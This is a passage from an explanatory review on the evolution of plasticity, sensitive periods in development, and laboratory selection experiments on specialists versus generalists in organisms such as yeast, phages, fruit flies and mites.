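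Vinton and colleagues found no evidence that plasticity had changed in either direction. They tested flies at five temperatures from 23 to 31 °C, both straight from their regimes and after two generations at 27 °C, which removes most effects of the parents' conditions. Average survival and egg production changed, but the regimes did not differ detectably in how strongly these traits depended on temperature. After the two generations at 27 °C, flies from the random regime laid about 25 per cent fewer eggs than flies from the constant one. Flies from the predictable regime had evolved longer lives, and by the tenth generation their death rate in the fitted model was about 24 per cent below that of the constant regime. Neither difference was visible in flies that came straight from their regimes. An earlier experiment with a related fruit fly, *Drosophila simulans*, had also found no change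 in plasticity.

The two results do not necessarily conflict. The flies evolved for 11 generations, and the algae for about 500. All three random populations also experienced the same sequence of temperatures, so some of their differences from the other flies may reflect that particular sequence rather than randomness in general. More importantly, every fly in the two varying regimes lived through the full range of temperatures every day, and even the random order stayed the same for a week. No fly had a consistently hot or cold life, so none could have developed a body suited to one. A closer counterpart to the algal experiment would give each generation of flies its own temperature and vary how well one generation's temperature predicts the next.

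## When should an organism put off committing itself?

In simple models of plasticity, an organism gets one cue and one chance to respond. Many real organisms receive a series of cues as they grow, so they can stay unspecialised for a while and choose later with better information. Such a delay is the closest biological counterpart to keeping options open. A dormant desert seed also delays committing itself, but it can gain from waiting even if it learns nothing. A young animal that delays specialising usually loses growing time, so it gains only if later cues improve its choice enough to outweigh that loss.

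### What is waiting worth?

Suppose an animal must develop into one of two specialists. A specialist that matches its environment has a fitness of 1, and a mismatched one has a fitness of about 0. The two environments are equally likely, and members of the same generation meet them independently, so strategies can be compared by their arithmetic mean fitness. An animal that commits at birth has an expected fitness of 0.5. One that waits loses a fraction k of its fitness but then receives a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time, so its expected fitness is 0.9(1 − k). Waiting is therefore better if k is below 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44.

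If one environment has an 80 per cent chance, committing to it at birth has an expected value of 0.8, so waiting is better only if k is below 0.11. If the chance is 95 per cent, waiting is never better, because a cue that points to the rarer environment is more likely to be wrong than right. The animal should therefore develop for the common environment whatever the cue indicates.

More generally, let p be the chance of the commoner environment, a the accuracy of the cue and m the fitness of a mismatched specialist. If a is greater than p, waiting pays when

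k < 1 − (p + (1 − p)m) / (a + (1 − a)m)

| Chance of the commoner environment (p) | Accuracy of the cue (a) | Fitness if mismatched (m) | Waiting pays if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.17 |

Delay is worthwhile when cues are informative, the animal starts out uncertain, mistakes are harmful and waiting does little harm. A variable environment alone doesn't make it worthwhile, because the value of waiting also depends on these other conditions. The two environments are equally common in the first row and the last two rows, but the highest acceptable k in those rows ranges from 0.17 to 0.44, and it would be zero if the cue were useless.

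The animal may also have a third choice, which is to become a fixed generalist. If a generalist has a fitness of 0.7 in both environments, waiting has to beat 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the limit in the first row falls to 0.22. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto (2019), in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, point out that when cues are poor, or gathering them takes too much from other activities, the best policy may be to gather little or no information and develop a generalist phenotype.

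The limits change if a whole generation shares one environment and one cue, because a genotype can then hedge. With even odds, the cue raises the best hedger's growth factor from 0.50 to 0.72, as in the earlier table, so waiting is better if k is below 0.31. With an 80 per cent chance of one environment, the limit is 0.22, twice as high as before. A lineage dies out when the rarer environment arrives unless it has produced some offspring suited to it, so a cue to that environment is more useful to the lineage.

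### Can the organism change back?

Waiting matters less if an organism can undo a commitment. An organism with reversible plasticity can lose a phenotype it has developed and produce another, while one with irreversible plasticity keeps the phenotype it has developed. Behaviour is often reversible. For example, in the cichlid fish *Astatotilapia burtoni*, males of any age change their behaviour and reproductive physiology within minutes of a change in their social group, according to *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*.

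Changes to body parts are often only partly reversible. Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2025), in *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments*, give the example of a freshwater snail, *Helisoma*, that thickens its shell when predators are near. The snail can fully reverse the thickening only if the predators disappear early in its development. The water flea *Daphnia barbata* can dismantle the defences it grows against the small crustacean *Triops*, but not those it grows against a predatory insect, the backswimmer.

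Most earlier theory linked reversibility to conditions that change within a lifetime. In the simulations of *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes*, for example, reversible plasticity evolved when the environment changed fast.

### Building a phenotype step by step

Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan's *Balancing sampling and specialization* (2011) models development as a series of small steps. An organism is born into one of two environments, such as a safe one and a dangerous one, and stays in it for life. It does not know which one it is in, but it inherits an estimate based on how often its ancestors met each. (The estimate is shorthand for how the organism responds and does not imply thought.) At each step the organism can either sample a cue or specialise a little towards one of two phenotypes, such as fast movement or heavy armour. Its fitness depends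 on how well its phenotype matches the environment after a fixed number of steps. An organism that delays specialising in order to sample has fewer steps left to build its phenotype.

Frankenhuis and Panchanathan found the best policies by working backwards from the last step to birth. At each step, they calculated the best action for every combination of cues and phenotype. In the resulting policies, organisms sampled first and specialised later.

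Suppose a safe and a dangerous environment are equally likely, and each cue is right 75 per cent of the time. If every cue indicates danger, the probability of danger rises from 50 per cent to 75, 90, 96 and 99 per cent after one, two, three and four cues. The first cue shifts the estimate by 25 percentage points and the fourth by only about 2. Later cues are therefore less useful, and they leave less time to act.

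The same calculation shows why some individuals commit earlier than others. After two cues, about 62 per cent of organisms have received two that agree, so they can be 90 per cent confident and specialise early. The other 38 per cent have received one of each, so they are as uncertain as they were at birth and continue to sample. Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2011), in *Individual differences in developmental plasticity may result from stochastic sampling*, argue that such luck can make individuals differ in how long they stay plastic, even if they have the same genes and live in the same environment. One in ten of the organisms with two matching cues has been misled, so some develop the wrong phenotype although the environment never changes.

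### When cues are free

Organisms can sometimes sample their environment while they grow. Panchanathan and Frankenhuis modeled this in a 2016 follow-up, in which organisms received a cue at every step and kept building. Each step raised fitness if it suited the environment and lowered it if it did not. As in the first model, organisms became less sensitive to cues with age, and some eventually ignored them entirely. Sensitivity fell faster when cues were more reliable.

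Some organisms in this model also continued towards their original phenotype after the evidence had begun to favour another. This can be the best policy if later steps towards a phenotype add more fitness than first steps. Suppose one more step towards armour adds 5 units of fitness if the environment is dangerous, while a first step towards speed adds 1 unit if it is safe. Ignoring penalties, the organism should keep building armour if the chance of danger is above one in six.

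If cues arrive whether or not an organism builds, it learns nothing extra by waiting, but it can still gain by avoiding mistakes. Suppose a correct step adds 1 unit of fitness and an incorrect one subtracts 1. An organism that is 60 per cent sure of its environment gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average from a step, so it should build. If an incorrect step subtracts 2, the average is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and it should wait until it is more than two-thirds sure. This agrees with the simulations in *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2022), where organisms never waited when rewards and penalties were equal but sometimes did when penalties were doubled.

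The size of the penalty also determines whether an unspecialised organism is fitter than a generalist. Suppose a generalist takes five steps towards each phenotype and an unspecialised organism takes none. If rewards and penalties are equal, both have the baseline fitness. If penalties are twice as large as rewards, the generalist gains 5 units and loses 10, so the unspecialised organism is fitter.

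### Undoing mistakes in a stable world

In their 2025 model, Walasek and colleagues allowed organisms to undo earlier steps in their development, either one at a time or all at once. Reversibility often evolved even though each organism's environment stayed the same throughout its life, a condition in which the older view held that it should have brought little benefit. It evolved because organisms that learn while they develop sometimes start in the wrong direction. When one environment was more common than the other, organisms undid steps most often if their cues were right 75 per cent of the time, because they mostly ignored weaker cues and made few mistakes with stronger ones.

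Being able to undo specialisation raised fitness only modestly. When every step counted equally, undoing one step at a time gave practically no advantage, since removing a wrong step takes as long as adding a right one and has the same effect on fitness. Undoing everything at once gave a small advantage. Both kinds of reversal helped more in unforgiving environments, where the first few wrong steps lowered fitness more than the first few right ones raised it. Many organisms in these environments reached maturity with no specialisation, through a mixture of waiting and undoing. Some dismantled a phenotype that was right for their environment because they were not sure enough that it was right to risk keeping it.

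These results come from a model in which building, undoing and sampling take only time. An animal that had to use energy to dismantle a shell would gain less from reversibility, while one that could reuse the material might gain more.

### Sensitive periods

A sensitive period is a time of life when experience shapes the phenotype more than the same experience would at other times. Biologists call it a critical period if plasticity then falls to zero. To find such periods in their models, Walasek and colleagues simulate pairs of identical twins and separate different pairs at different ages. After the separation, whenever one twin receives a cue for the first environment, the other receives a cue for the second. If twins separated early end up more different than twins separated late, there is an early sensitive period.

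In stable environments, plasticity is usually highest at the start and declines as organisms become better informed and run out of time. In the 2022 model, where the environment could change during development and organisms could not undo developmental steps, critical periods never evolved. When the environment changed often, sensitivity usually peaked towards the end of development, because the latest cues were the best guide to adult conditions.

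Frequent change did not always favour plasticity, however. If one environment was more common than the other and adulthood was long, the best policy was to ignore all cues and specialise for the more common environment, because the adult would meet it more often in the long run. Adults in this model could not adjust, but in an earlier model by Barbara Fischer and colleagues, organisms could change their phenotype at any age and gained fitness throughout life. Their sensitivity peaked at or soon after birth, and stayed moderate later in life if conditions were likely to change.

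### Do real organisms wait for better information?

Soapberry bugs provide evidence that initial uncertainty about the environment matters. In Oklahoma, where storms make the ratio of males to females unpredictable, males guard their mates more when rivals are common. In Florida, where the ratio is steadier, males guard their mates the same amount even when researchers vary the ratio in the laboratory. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019) note in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* that the soapberry bug study did not examine whether the bugs are more sensitive at some ages than at others.

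Experiments that withhold or obscure cues come closer to testing whether animals delay commitment. Young zebra finches without an adult tutor can learn songs for longer, and rat pups raised in constant white noise develop specialised hearing later. Both results fit the prediction that animals without good information stay uncommitted. But deprivation also affects the brain in other ways, some harmful, so a longer sensitive period may not be an adaptation. A related prediction is that people with more consistent early experiences lose plasticity sooner, but in 2019 Frankenhuis and Walasek knew of no tests of it.

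A more recent review, *The evolution of sensitive periods beyond early ontogeny* (Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis, 2025), describes two experiments with fruit flies that tested other parts of the theory. In the first, researchers paired a fruity smell with electric shocks, and flies that had been strongly attracted to the smell changed their behaviour more than flies that had been moderately attracted. This fits the prediction that a cue has more effect when it contradicts the inherited estimate. In the second, flies evolved the ability to learn where to lay their eggs when the best site changed predictably between generations, but not when the best site stayed the same and the cue to it was unreliable. Each experiment manipulated cues at only one age, so neither could show when flies are most sensitive to them.

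Evidence on timing is mixed. Gray treefrog tadpoles developed defences against predators throughout their growth, but at later stages they responded less and were less able to change how they were developing. Walasek and colleagues' 2022 model predicts such a decline when conditions rarely change and cues are moderately reliable, though nobody knows how reliable the tadpoles' cues were. In the freshwater snail *Physa acuta*, those exposed to predators late in development grew the strongest shells, but the difference between them and snails exposed earlier was not statistically significant.

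Researchers raised genetically identical Amazon mollies, fish that reproduce by cloning, in nearly identical, safe tanks. The fish's plasticity rose during the first weeks of life, although the simplest prediction was that it would be highest at the start in these conditions. The researchers suggest that the fish inherit an expectation of danger, so cues of safety at first make them less certain. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They could test it by comparing fish from dangerous and safe waters, since only those from dangerous waters should show the early rise.

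According to the 2025 review, no one has yet evolved a sensitive period in the laboratory. Researchers could try by giving different populations reliable cues at different ages and, after many generations, measuring the age at which each population responds most.

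## What evolves when laboratory populations face changing conditions?

Theorists modeling specialists and generalists assume a trade-off between breadth and performance, then calculate which type would win. Biologists test whether that type evolves by keeping some populations in constant conditions and others in changing ones for many generations, then measuring how well each does in every condition. Populations kept in changing conditions often evolve to do well in a wider range of conditions than those kept in constant ones. Results are mixed on whether this breadth lowers performance, and a few experiments have produced generalists that match specialists in every condition tested.

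### How a selection experiment works

Researchers start with one ancestor or one mixed stock and divide it among many populations. Some populations live in one condition, some in another, and some alternate between the two. The researchers do not choose which individuals breed, so the types that leave the most descendants in each treatment take over. Each treatment needs several replicate populations because a useful mutation may turn up in one by luck. If most replicates change in the same way, the treatment is probably responsible. At the end, the researchers test populations from every treatment in every condition. Microbes suit this work because they can go through hundreds of generations in two months, and researchers can freeze the ancestor and revive it later for comparison.

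These tests measure how well a population performs, but not how it does so. A population that grows well in both heat and cold may consist of fixed generalists, plastic individuals or two kinds of specialist living together. Researchers can rule out the last possibility by testing descendants of a single cell.

Whether a generalist counts as "no-cost" also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an ancestor has a fitness of 1 in both heat and cold. Heat specialists evolve a fitness of 1.3 in heat and 0.9 in cold, cold specialists evolve the reverse, and a population that alternates between heat and cold reaches 1.15 in both. The alternating population is fitter than its ancestor in both conditions. It is also above the straight line between the specialists on a plot like Levins' fitness set, because that line passes through 1.1 in both conditions. But it is less fit than the heat specialists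 in heat and the cold specialists in cold. Researchers have used all three comparisons, so a "no-cost" generalist in one experiment might not count as one in another.

### Algae and flies

In 2002 Rees Kassen reviewed these experiments in *The experimental evolution of specialists, generalists, and the maintenance of diversity*. He found that niche breadth, the range of conditions in which a population does well, usually evolves to match the variation the population meets. Kassen and Graham Bell had studied one of the main examples, the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*, which can live by photosynthesis in the light or on acetate in the dark. Lines grown alternately in light and dark tended to become generalists. There were exceptions to the pattern, including populations that adapted to constant conditions but not to variable ones.

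Lines that evolved in the light can differ from lines that evolved in the dark even if neither has lost fitness in either condition. If light lines gain 30 per cent in fitness in the light and 10 per cent in the dark, and dark lines gain the reverse, each does better than the other in the condition it evolved in. A plot of fitness in the light against fitness in the dark then slopes downwards, as it would with a trade-off, although both have improved in both conditions.

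Later reviewers have been less confident than Kassen. Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022), in *Effective specialist or jack of all trades*, judge that most studies have not clearly shown that variable conditions produce generalists and constant ones produce specialists. They cite one of the *Chlamydomonas* experiments both as support for this idea and as an example of an unclear result.

*Temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists in experimental populations* (Condon, Cooper and colleagues, 2013) supported only part of the expectation that constant environments produce specialists and variable ones produce generalists. The researchers used 20 populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* that had evolved for three years with temperature either constant, varying from place to place, or changing over time. They raised flies from each population at two temperatures and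 counted their eggs at eight. Constant temperatures did not produce specialists, and variation between places did not produce generalists. But flies from the populations where temperature changed over time laid more eggs than the others at all eight temperatures.

This result differs from the compromise that Levins' diagrams predict, in which a generalist does worse than each specialist in that specialist's own environment. One possible reason is that the fitness set shows the best that any phenotype can achieve, and a real population may not have reached that limit. Until it does, a mutation can raise fitness at every temperature, and changing conditions may favour such mutations more strongly than constant conditions do. But egg counts measure only one part of fitness, and these flies may have lost something else, such as lifespan. By contrast, random temperature changes reduced egg-laying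 in the much shorter Oxford fly experiment described earlier.

### Yeast in salt and copper

Experiments with only a few populations per treatment can miss rare outcomes. Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes*, followed 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for about 500 generations. Each lineage carried a short DNA tag, so the researchers could grow many together and count tags to measure how fast each one spread. Some lineages lived in a constant 0, 40 or 80 per cent of the salt concentration that kills the ancestor. For others, the concentration switched every day, or about every ten generations, between 0 and 40, 20 and 60, 40 and 80, or 0 and 80 per cent. A parallel set of lineages received copper instead of salt.

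Constant salt treatments produced a clear trade-off: lineages evolved in high salt lost fitness in salt-free medium, and vice versa. Copper produced no such trade-off. Lineages evolved in high copper did about as well as the ancestor in copper-free medium, and lineages never exposed to copper often became fitter in it.

Fasanello and colleagues found that, on average, the alternating lineages fell below the line between the two sets of specialists in seven of the eight alternating treatments. These included every copper treatment, even though adapting to high copper had done no harm elsewhere. The alternating lineages probably fell short because they spend only part of their time in each condition and so adapt more slowly. Fasanello and colleagues also describe the pattern as a likely version of bet-hedging, but slow adaptation could produce it without any benefit from reduced risk.

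Individual lineages varied widely around these averages.

| Position relative to the line between specialists | Salt | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Below | 58 (55%) | 46 (52%) |
| No detectable difference | 30 (29%) | 34 (39%) |
| Above | 17 (16%) | 8 (9%) |

(The paper gives 82 per cent for the 46 copper lineages below the line, but 46 out of 88 is 52 per cent.)

Fasanello and colleagues conclude that some generalists can outcompete specialists even in the specialists' own environments. The table does not show how many generalists did this, because a lineage can lie above the line and still do worse than each specialist in that specialist's own environment, as in the example with heat and cold. The line also joins the averages of the specialist lineages, which varied too, so a lineage above it may not have beaten the best specialists.

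Fasanello and colleagues suggest that alternating conditions may help populations evolve generalists that could not evolve under constant conditions. Suppose one mutation lowers fitness by 5 per cent in salt and raises it by 10 per cent without salt, and a second mutation then makes the combination beneficial in both. In constant salt, selection removes the first mutation before the second can arise. Under alternation, the first has a geometric mean fitness of √(0.95 × 1.10), or about 1.02, so it can spread. This would explain the rare lineages above the line, but the experiment did not test it.

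*Experimental evolution reveals bifunctional genetic solutions to loss of trpF* (2026) reports a similar result in single genes. The experiment used a strain of *Salmonella* that lacked a gene for making the amino acid tryptophan. Nutrients ran out from time to time, so the bacteria needed the missing function only intermittently. They recovered through mutations in at least two other genes. This suggests that alternating demands can favour a version of a gene that meets both needs, even if it is not the best for either. Earlier experiments used continuous selection but also differed in other ways, so the comparison is indirect.

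### Generalists without a measured cost

Some experiments have produced generalists that meet the strictest standard, matching each specialist in its own environment. *Evolution of thermal performance curves*, a review of temperature experiments, reports that populations of *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal-like organism, did at least as well as the specialists at both high and low temperatures after evolving under random daily changes between the two. Experiments on the bacterium *Serratia marcescens* had a similar result, and its generalists also coped better with stresses they had never encountered. But they had become less invasive and less virulent, drawbacks that a researcher measuring only growth would have missed.

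Greenrod, Cazares and colleagues (2026), in *Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity*, obtained different results from two phages (viruses that infect bacteria) in the same experiment. For 15 days, they grew six populations of each phage at a constant 37 °C, six at a constant 42 °C and six at temperatures that alternated daily between the two. They then measured how many phages each population produced in a few hours at each temperature.

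The phage φ14–1 initially grew poorly at 42 °C. Populations that had evolved under alternating temperatures reached average densities at 42 °C about 400 times higher than those kept at a constant 37 °C, but about 300 times lower than those kept at a constant 42 °C. At 37 °C the treatments did not differ, perhaps because the phages had already stopped multiplying when the researchers counted them. The average for the alternating populations may combine different outcomes, since two of the six carried mutations in a gene that had mutated in every population kept at a constant 42 °C.

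The other phage, φLUZ19, became a generalist with no measured disadvantage. At both 37 °C and 42 °C, its alternating lines grew as well as lines kept constantly at that temperature. The two temperatures did require different adaptations, since lines from constant 37 °C did about 80 times worse at 42 °C than the alternating lines, and lines from constant 42 °C did about three times worse at 37 °C.

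The result changed when the two phages evolved together and competed for the same bacteria. At 37 °C, alternating lines of φLUZ19 reached about a seventh of the density of lines that had evolved alone, and at 42 °C they reached about a third. Competition had no such effect on φLUZ19 at constant temperatures. Competition helped φ14–1, whose alternating lines adapted to 42 °C much better than those that had evolved alone. Greenrod and colleagues suggest that a phage facing both a competitor and changing temperatures has fewer useful mutations to draw on, and that selection spreads those mutations less effectively. Most experiments on niche breadth study one species alone, so they may overestimate how easily generalists evolve in nature.

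A disadvantage of being a generalist may also take time to appear. In an experiment on the wheat curl mite, a tiny crop pest, Skoracka and colleagues kept ten lines on wheat, ten on barley and ten alternating between the two every three generations. All the lines came from wheat fields, so barley was the new host. After 45 generations, the alternating lines produced about 2.9 times as many mites on barley in two weeks as the original stock had, roughly matching the barley specialists. On wheat, they produced a little over half as many as the wheat specialists. By generation 60, they also produced about 24 per cent fewer mites on barley than the barley specialists.

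Skoracka and colleagues infer that the specialists kept adapting to barley after the alternating lines had fallen behind, but the tests at generations 45 and 60 used different numbers of mites and plants, which could account for some of the change. The alternating lines also did better on plants that no line had encountered during the experiment. On rye, they produced 1.4 times as many mites as the wheat specialists and 1.9 times as many as the barley specialists. On brome, a wild grass, they produced 24 times as many as the wheat specialists and 2.4 times as many as the barley specialists. The alternating lines had therefore gained more than separate adaptations to two crops, but the researchers could not tell whether the advantage came from a general ability to cope with plant defences or from greater genetic variety within the lines.

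### How fast should conditions change?

If conditions change only once in hundreds of generations, a specialist can take over before each change. If they change more often, no specialist has time to take over, and a genotype that does fairly well in both conditions may become more common. Greenrod and colleagues tested only one rate of change themselves, but they summarise earlier work on temperature as showing that moderate rates favour generalists, while very slow or very rapid change leads to much the same adaptation as constant conditions.

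*Evolving generalists in switching rugged landscapes* describes earlier models that make a different prediction about rapid change. They found that slow change favours random switching between specialised forms, while change faster than cell division favours a single generalist. Gilchrist's model and Lynch and Gabriel's showed that when conditions change within a lifetime, the outcome depends on whether the effects of good and bad periods add or multiply. Rapid change can therefore favour different types in different organisms.

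The experiments cover only part of this range. The table gives the number of generations between changes, including those in two experiments described below.

| Experiment | Generations between changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mites on wheat and barley | 3 | Generalists, worse than both specialists by generation 60 |
| *E. coli* at 15 and 43 °C | Up to about 8 | Some generalists, with no specialists from constant temperatures for comparison |
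| Yeast in salt or copper | About 10 | Mostly costly generalists, a few above the line |
| Yeast with a drug and a new food, fast changes | 8 and 24 | Little adaptation |
| Yeast with a drug and a new food, slow changes | 48 and 144 | Specialists or generalists, depending on the order |

The rows show no clear pattern, and the experiments differ in too many other ways to reveal one. Comparisons within one experiment are more informative. Boyer, Hérissant and Sherlock (2021), in *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution*, moved yeast between two media for 192 generations. One contained glucose and the antifungal drug fluconazole. The other had no drug and contained glycerol and ethanol, which yeast uses more slowly than glucose. Yeast adapted more slowly in the second medium, so the researchers kept it there for three times as many generations.

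With fast regular changes, the 100 most common lineages made up only 3 to 7 per cent of the population at the end, which suggests that few mutants had gained a large advantage. With slow changes, their share was 84 per cent if the drug came first and 20 per cent if it came second. When the drug came first, the mutants that took over resisted it but had no advantage in the other medium. When the drug came second, the mutants that had begun to spread in the first medium were often generalists with some resistance to the drug, which then removed most of their competitors. Similar generalists also evolved in a population that was never exposed to the drug, so a constant environment can produce a generalist by accident.

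Boyer and colleagues also found that a change in conditions can itself lower fitness. When they tested mutants for 40 uninterrupted generations in each medium, success in one was unrelated to success in the other. When they switched the mutants back and forth, those that did well in glycerol and ethanol tended to do badly during their short periods with the drug. The researchers suspect that cells pause growth while they adjust to a change. If a population pauses for six hours after each change, it loses half its growing time when conditions change every 12 hours, but 5 per cent when they change every five days.

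Yeast can evolve to pause for less time when its sugar source changes. *Different Levels of Catabolite Repression Optimize Growth in Stable and Variable Environments* (2014) describes natural strains and evolved mutants that adjust quickly to a new sugar and have similar fitness across different environments. It suggests that many experiments find only specialists because they select more strongly for fast growth on each food than for quick switching between foods. If the food changes often enough, selection for quick switching should be stronger. In *Adaptation to fluctuations in temperature by nine species of bacteria*, Saarinen, Laakso and colleagues (2018) exposed bacteria to rapid changes between 20 and 40 °C. Overall, these populations later grew to higher densities under the same changes than populations that had been kept at a constant 30 °C.

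Changing conditions can also help a population adapt to an environment that is almost too harsh to survive in. Schaum, Buckling and colleagues (2018), in *Environmental fluctuations accelerate molecular evolution of thermal tolerance in a marine diatom*, found that an alga adapted slowly to a constant 32 °C but quickly when the temperature moved between mild and severe. The mild periods probably let the population recover and produce more mutants. Such periods are not always enough, however. In an earlier experiment, wheat curl mites that alternated between wheat and brome, a poor host, died out, though more slowly than those on brome alone. *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist* points out that slower changes make it easier to adapt to a poor host. The mites also tended to avoid brome, which would have reduced selection for using it.

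### Regular and random change

The experiments also give conflicting results on whether regular or random changes are more likely to produce generalists. In *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* (2021), Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues kept 24 populations of *E. coli* for about 600 generations at temperatures that alternated between 15 and 43 °C. In eight populations, the temperature changed whenever the culture reached one set density ("slow" change). In another eight, it changed at three densities in each growth cycle ("fast" change), and in the last eight, it changed after random lengths of time. The researchers then tested one clone from each population and called it a generalist if it grew significantly faster than its ancestor at both temperatures.

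The regular treatments produced more generalists than the random one (p = 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Lambros and colleagues also write that random change favoured specialists, but they detected no difference in the number of specialists (p = 0.67). The fast and slow treatments did not differ detectably in how many generalists they produced (p = 0.31), which is unsurprising because they were similar. The researchers diluted each culture about 200-fold at the start of a cycle, so it doubled seven to eight times before the next dilution. The first temperature change came after about six doublings in the fast treatment and between six and seven in the slow one.

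The regular and random treatments also differed in how much growth they required. Under regular change, a population stayed at 15 °C until it reached the set density, however slowly it grew, whereas under random change it left after 5 to 15 hours even if it had barely grown. The regular treatments therefore selected more consistently for growth in the cold, which could have produced the extra generalists even if regularity itself had no effect.

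Boyer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that random changes tended to favour generalists. But they grew only one large population under each sequence, and one of their random sequences began with the same 144 generations in glycerol and ethanol as the slow sequence that produced generalists. The order of the media could therefore explain the result. The *Paramecium* generalists also evolved under random change, so generalists can evolve without regular change. A clearer test would use many random sequences and match the amount of growth in each condition to that of populations under regular change.

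### How far the results reach

Most of these experiments use only two conditions. A single mutation may improve performance in both by chance, but it is less likely to do so across twenty. The tests on unfamiliar plants and stresses suggest that breadth can extend beyond the conditions in which the populations evolved, but researchers have run few such tests.

The experiments are also short. Fasanello and colleagues cite a review of 40 studies in which trade-offs were less common after shorter periods of adaptation and when conditions varied over time rather than between places. This finding and the later decline of the alternating mites on barley both fit the idea that populations far from their limits can improve everywhere at first. So generalists with no measured trade-off after a few hundred generations may have one after several thousand.

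Most of the evidence comes from microbes, and many experiments start with nearly identical cells, so evolution depends on new mutations. The flies and mites came from more varied stocks, in which useful combinations of genes may already exist. *Fluctuating Environments Maintain Genetic Diversity through Neutral Fitness Effects and Balancing Selection* points out two further problems with the usual method of growing microbes in batches. Each transfer to fresh medium passes on only part of the population, so some mutations disappear by chance. Nutrients also run down as the population grows, so a supposedly constant environment changes every day.

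Changing and constant treatments often differ in their average conditions as well as in how much they vary. A population that alternates between no salt and 80 per cent of the lethal concentration experiences 40 per cent on average, so a constant 40 per cent is a useful comparison. Fasanello and colleagues included this treatment for both salt and copper, and most of its lineages showed no loss of fitness at either 0 or 80 per cent, so changing conditions were not necessary to avoid such losses. Experiments that compare an alternating treatment only with its two extremes can't separate the effect of variation from the effect of an intermediate average.

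## Why do specialists persist?

Some generalists in these experiments matched specialists in every condition researchers tested, which makes it harder to explain why generalists have not replaced specialists in nature. Biologists have proposed four main explanations: genes that help in one environment may do harm in another, unused abilities may decay, generalists may adapt more slowly, and competition may favour rare types. More than one explanation can apply to the same species.

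### Genes that help in one environment and harm in another

A mutation shows antagonistic pleiotropy if it raises fitness in one environment and lowers it in another. If most useful mutations were like this, a generalist could rarely match a specialist.

Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, measured how often mutations in *E. coli* are antagonistic, meaning that they help growth on one food and harm it on another. They restarted each of 38 lines from one random colony every day, which kept selection weak and let almost any mutation survive. They then found 80 cases in which bacteria differed from their immediate ancestor by a single mutation, and measured growth on 11 foods, including sugars. Across all mutations and pairs of foods, the effects were antagonistic in 11 per cent of cases and of the same kind on both foods in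 35 per cent. If effects on different foods had been independent, about 16 per cent of all cases would have been antagonistic. For beneficial mutations, 4 per cent of cases were antagonistic and 13 per cent had the same kind of effect on both foods.

Harmful side effects may still matter to a species that uses many foods. Of the 80 mutations, 72 were antagonistic for at least one of the 55 pairs. Sane and colleagues also treated any change in growth below 5 per cent as no change, but selection in a large population can act on much smaller differences.

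Other evidence is mixed. *Field-based insights to the evolution of specialization* reports that in both of the related plants described earlier, the specialist and the generalist, genotypes that did well at one level of light or crowding could also do well at others. *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite* instead finds a probable disadvantage of specialisation and attributes it to antagonistic pleiotropy, because the experiment was too short, and the parasite populations too small, for many harmful mutations to accumulate. But harmful mutations can also spread by chance in small populations, so this argument is not conclusive.

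Generalists could evolve even if antagonistic pleiotropy were common. *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion* (Bono, Draghi and Turner, 2020) describes experiments on φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Most mutations that let it infect a new host made it grow worse on its usual one, but a few had almost no effect there or helped. One such mutation is enough to produce a generalist with little or no loss of growth on its usual host, and later mutations can repair the harm done by the more damaging ones.

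### Abilities that decay without use

Like spore-making in *Bacillus*, the ability to digest a food can decay through mutation in a population that never encounters that food. Losing the ability did not help the population, but the result looks like a trade-off because the population does well on its usual food and badly on others.

Draghi (2021), in *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs*, recounts a dispute about Richard Lenski's long-running *E. coli* experiment, in which bacteria living on glucose lost the ability to use several other foods. A 2000 analysis attributed the losses to trade-offs, but a 2014 re-examination found that the accumulation of mutations was the main cause.

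Decay helps explain why specialists remain specialists, since recovering a lost ability may take many mutations. It does not explain how they withstand competition from a generalist that regularly uses both environments, because selection maintains both of the generalist's abilities. Decay threatens a generalist mainly when one environment is rare, as in the earlier drought example, because selection then acts only weakly on abilities used there. Draghi notes that models based on decay produce specialists only if the second environment is very rare or unproductive.

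### Slower adaptation

In 1996 Michael Whitlock argued that a specialist can outcompete a generalist by adapting faster, even if being a generalist does no direct harm. Suppose a mutation raises a parasite's fitness by 2 per cent in one host and has no effect in another. Its advantage is 2 per cent in a specialist on the first host, but averages 1 per cent in a generalist split equally between the two. In a large population, a new beneficial mutation's chance of taking over is about twice its advantage, so the chance is about 4 per cent in the specialist and 2 per cent in the generalist. The mutation also takes longer to spread in the generalist. If both hosts keep evolving new defences, a specialist on each can therefore keep up better than the generalist.

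A generalist may make up some of this difference by having a larger population. If using two hosts doubles its population, twice as many mutations arise, which cancels the lower chance that each one succeeds. Bono and colleagues list the effect of population size as an open question.

Generalists may also have low evolvability, meaning a low capacity to produce useful variation, for two further reasons. A mutation has to be acceptable in every environment a generalist uses, so fewer mutations qualify. The mutations that first broadened its range may also block later improvements. When researchers exposed φ6 to a new host, specialist viruses could infect it through at least nine different mutations in several genes, but generalists could do so through only one or two, in a single gene. In another experiment, specialists adapted to the usual host faster than generalists evolving on two hosts.

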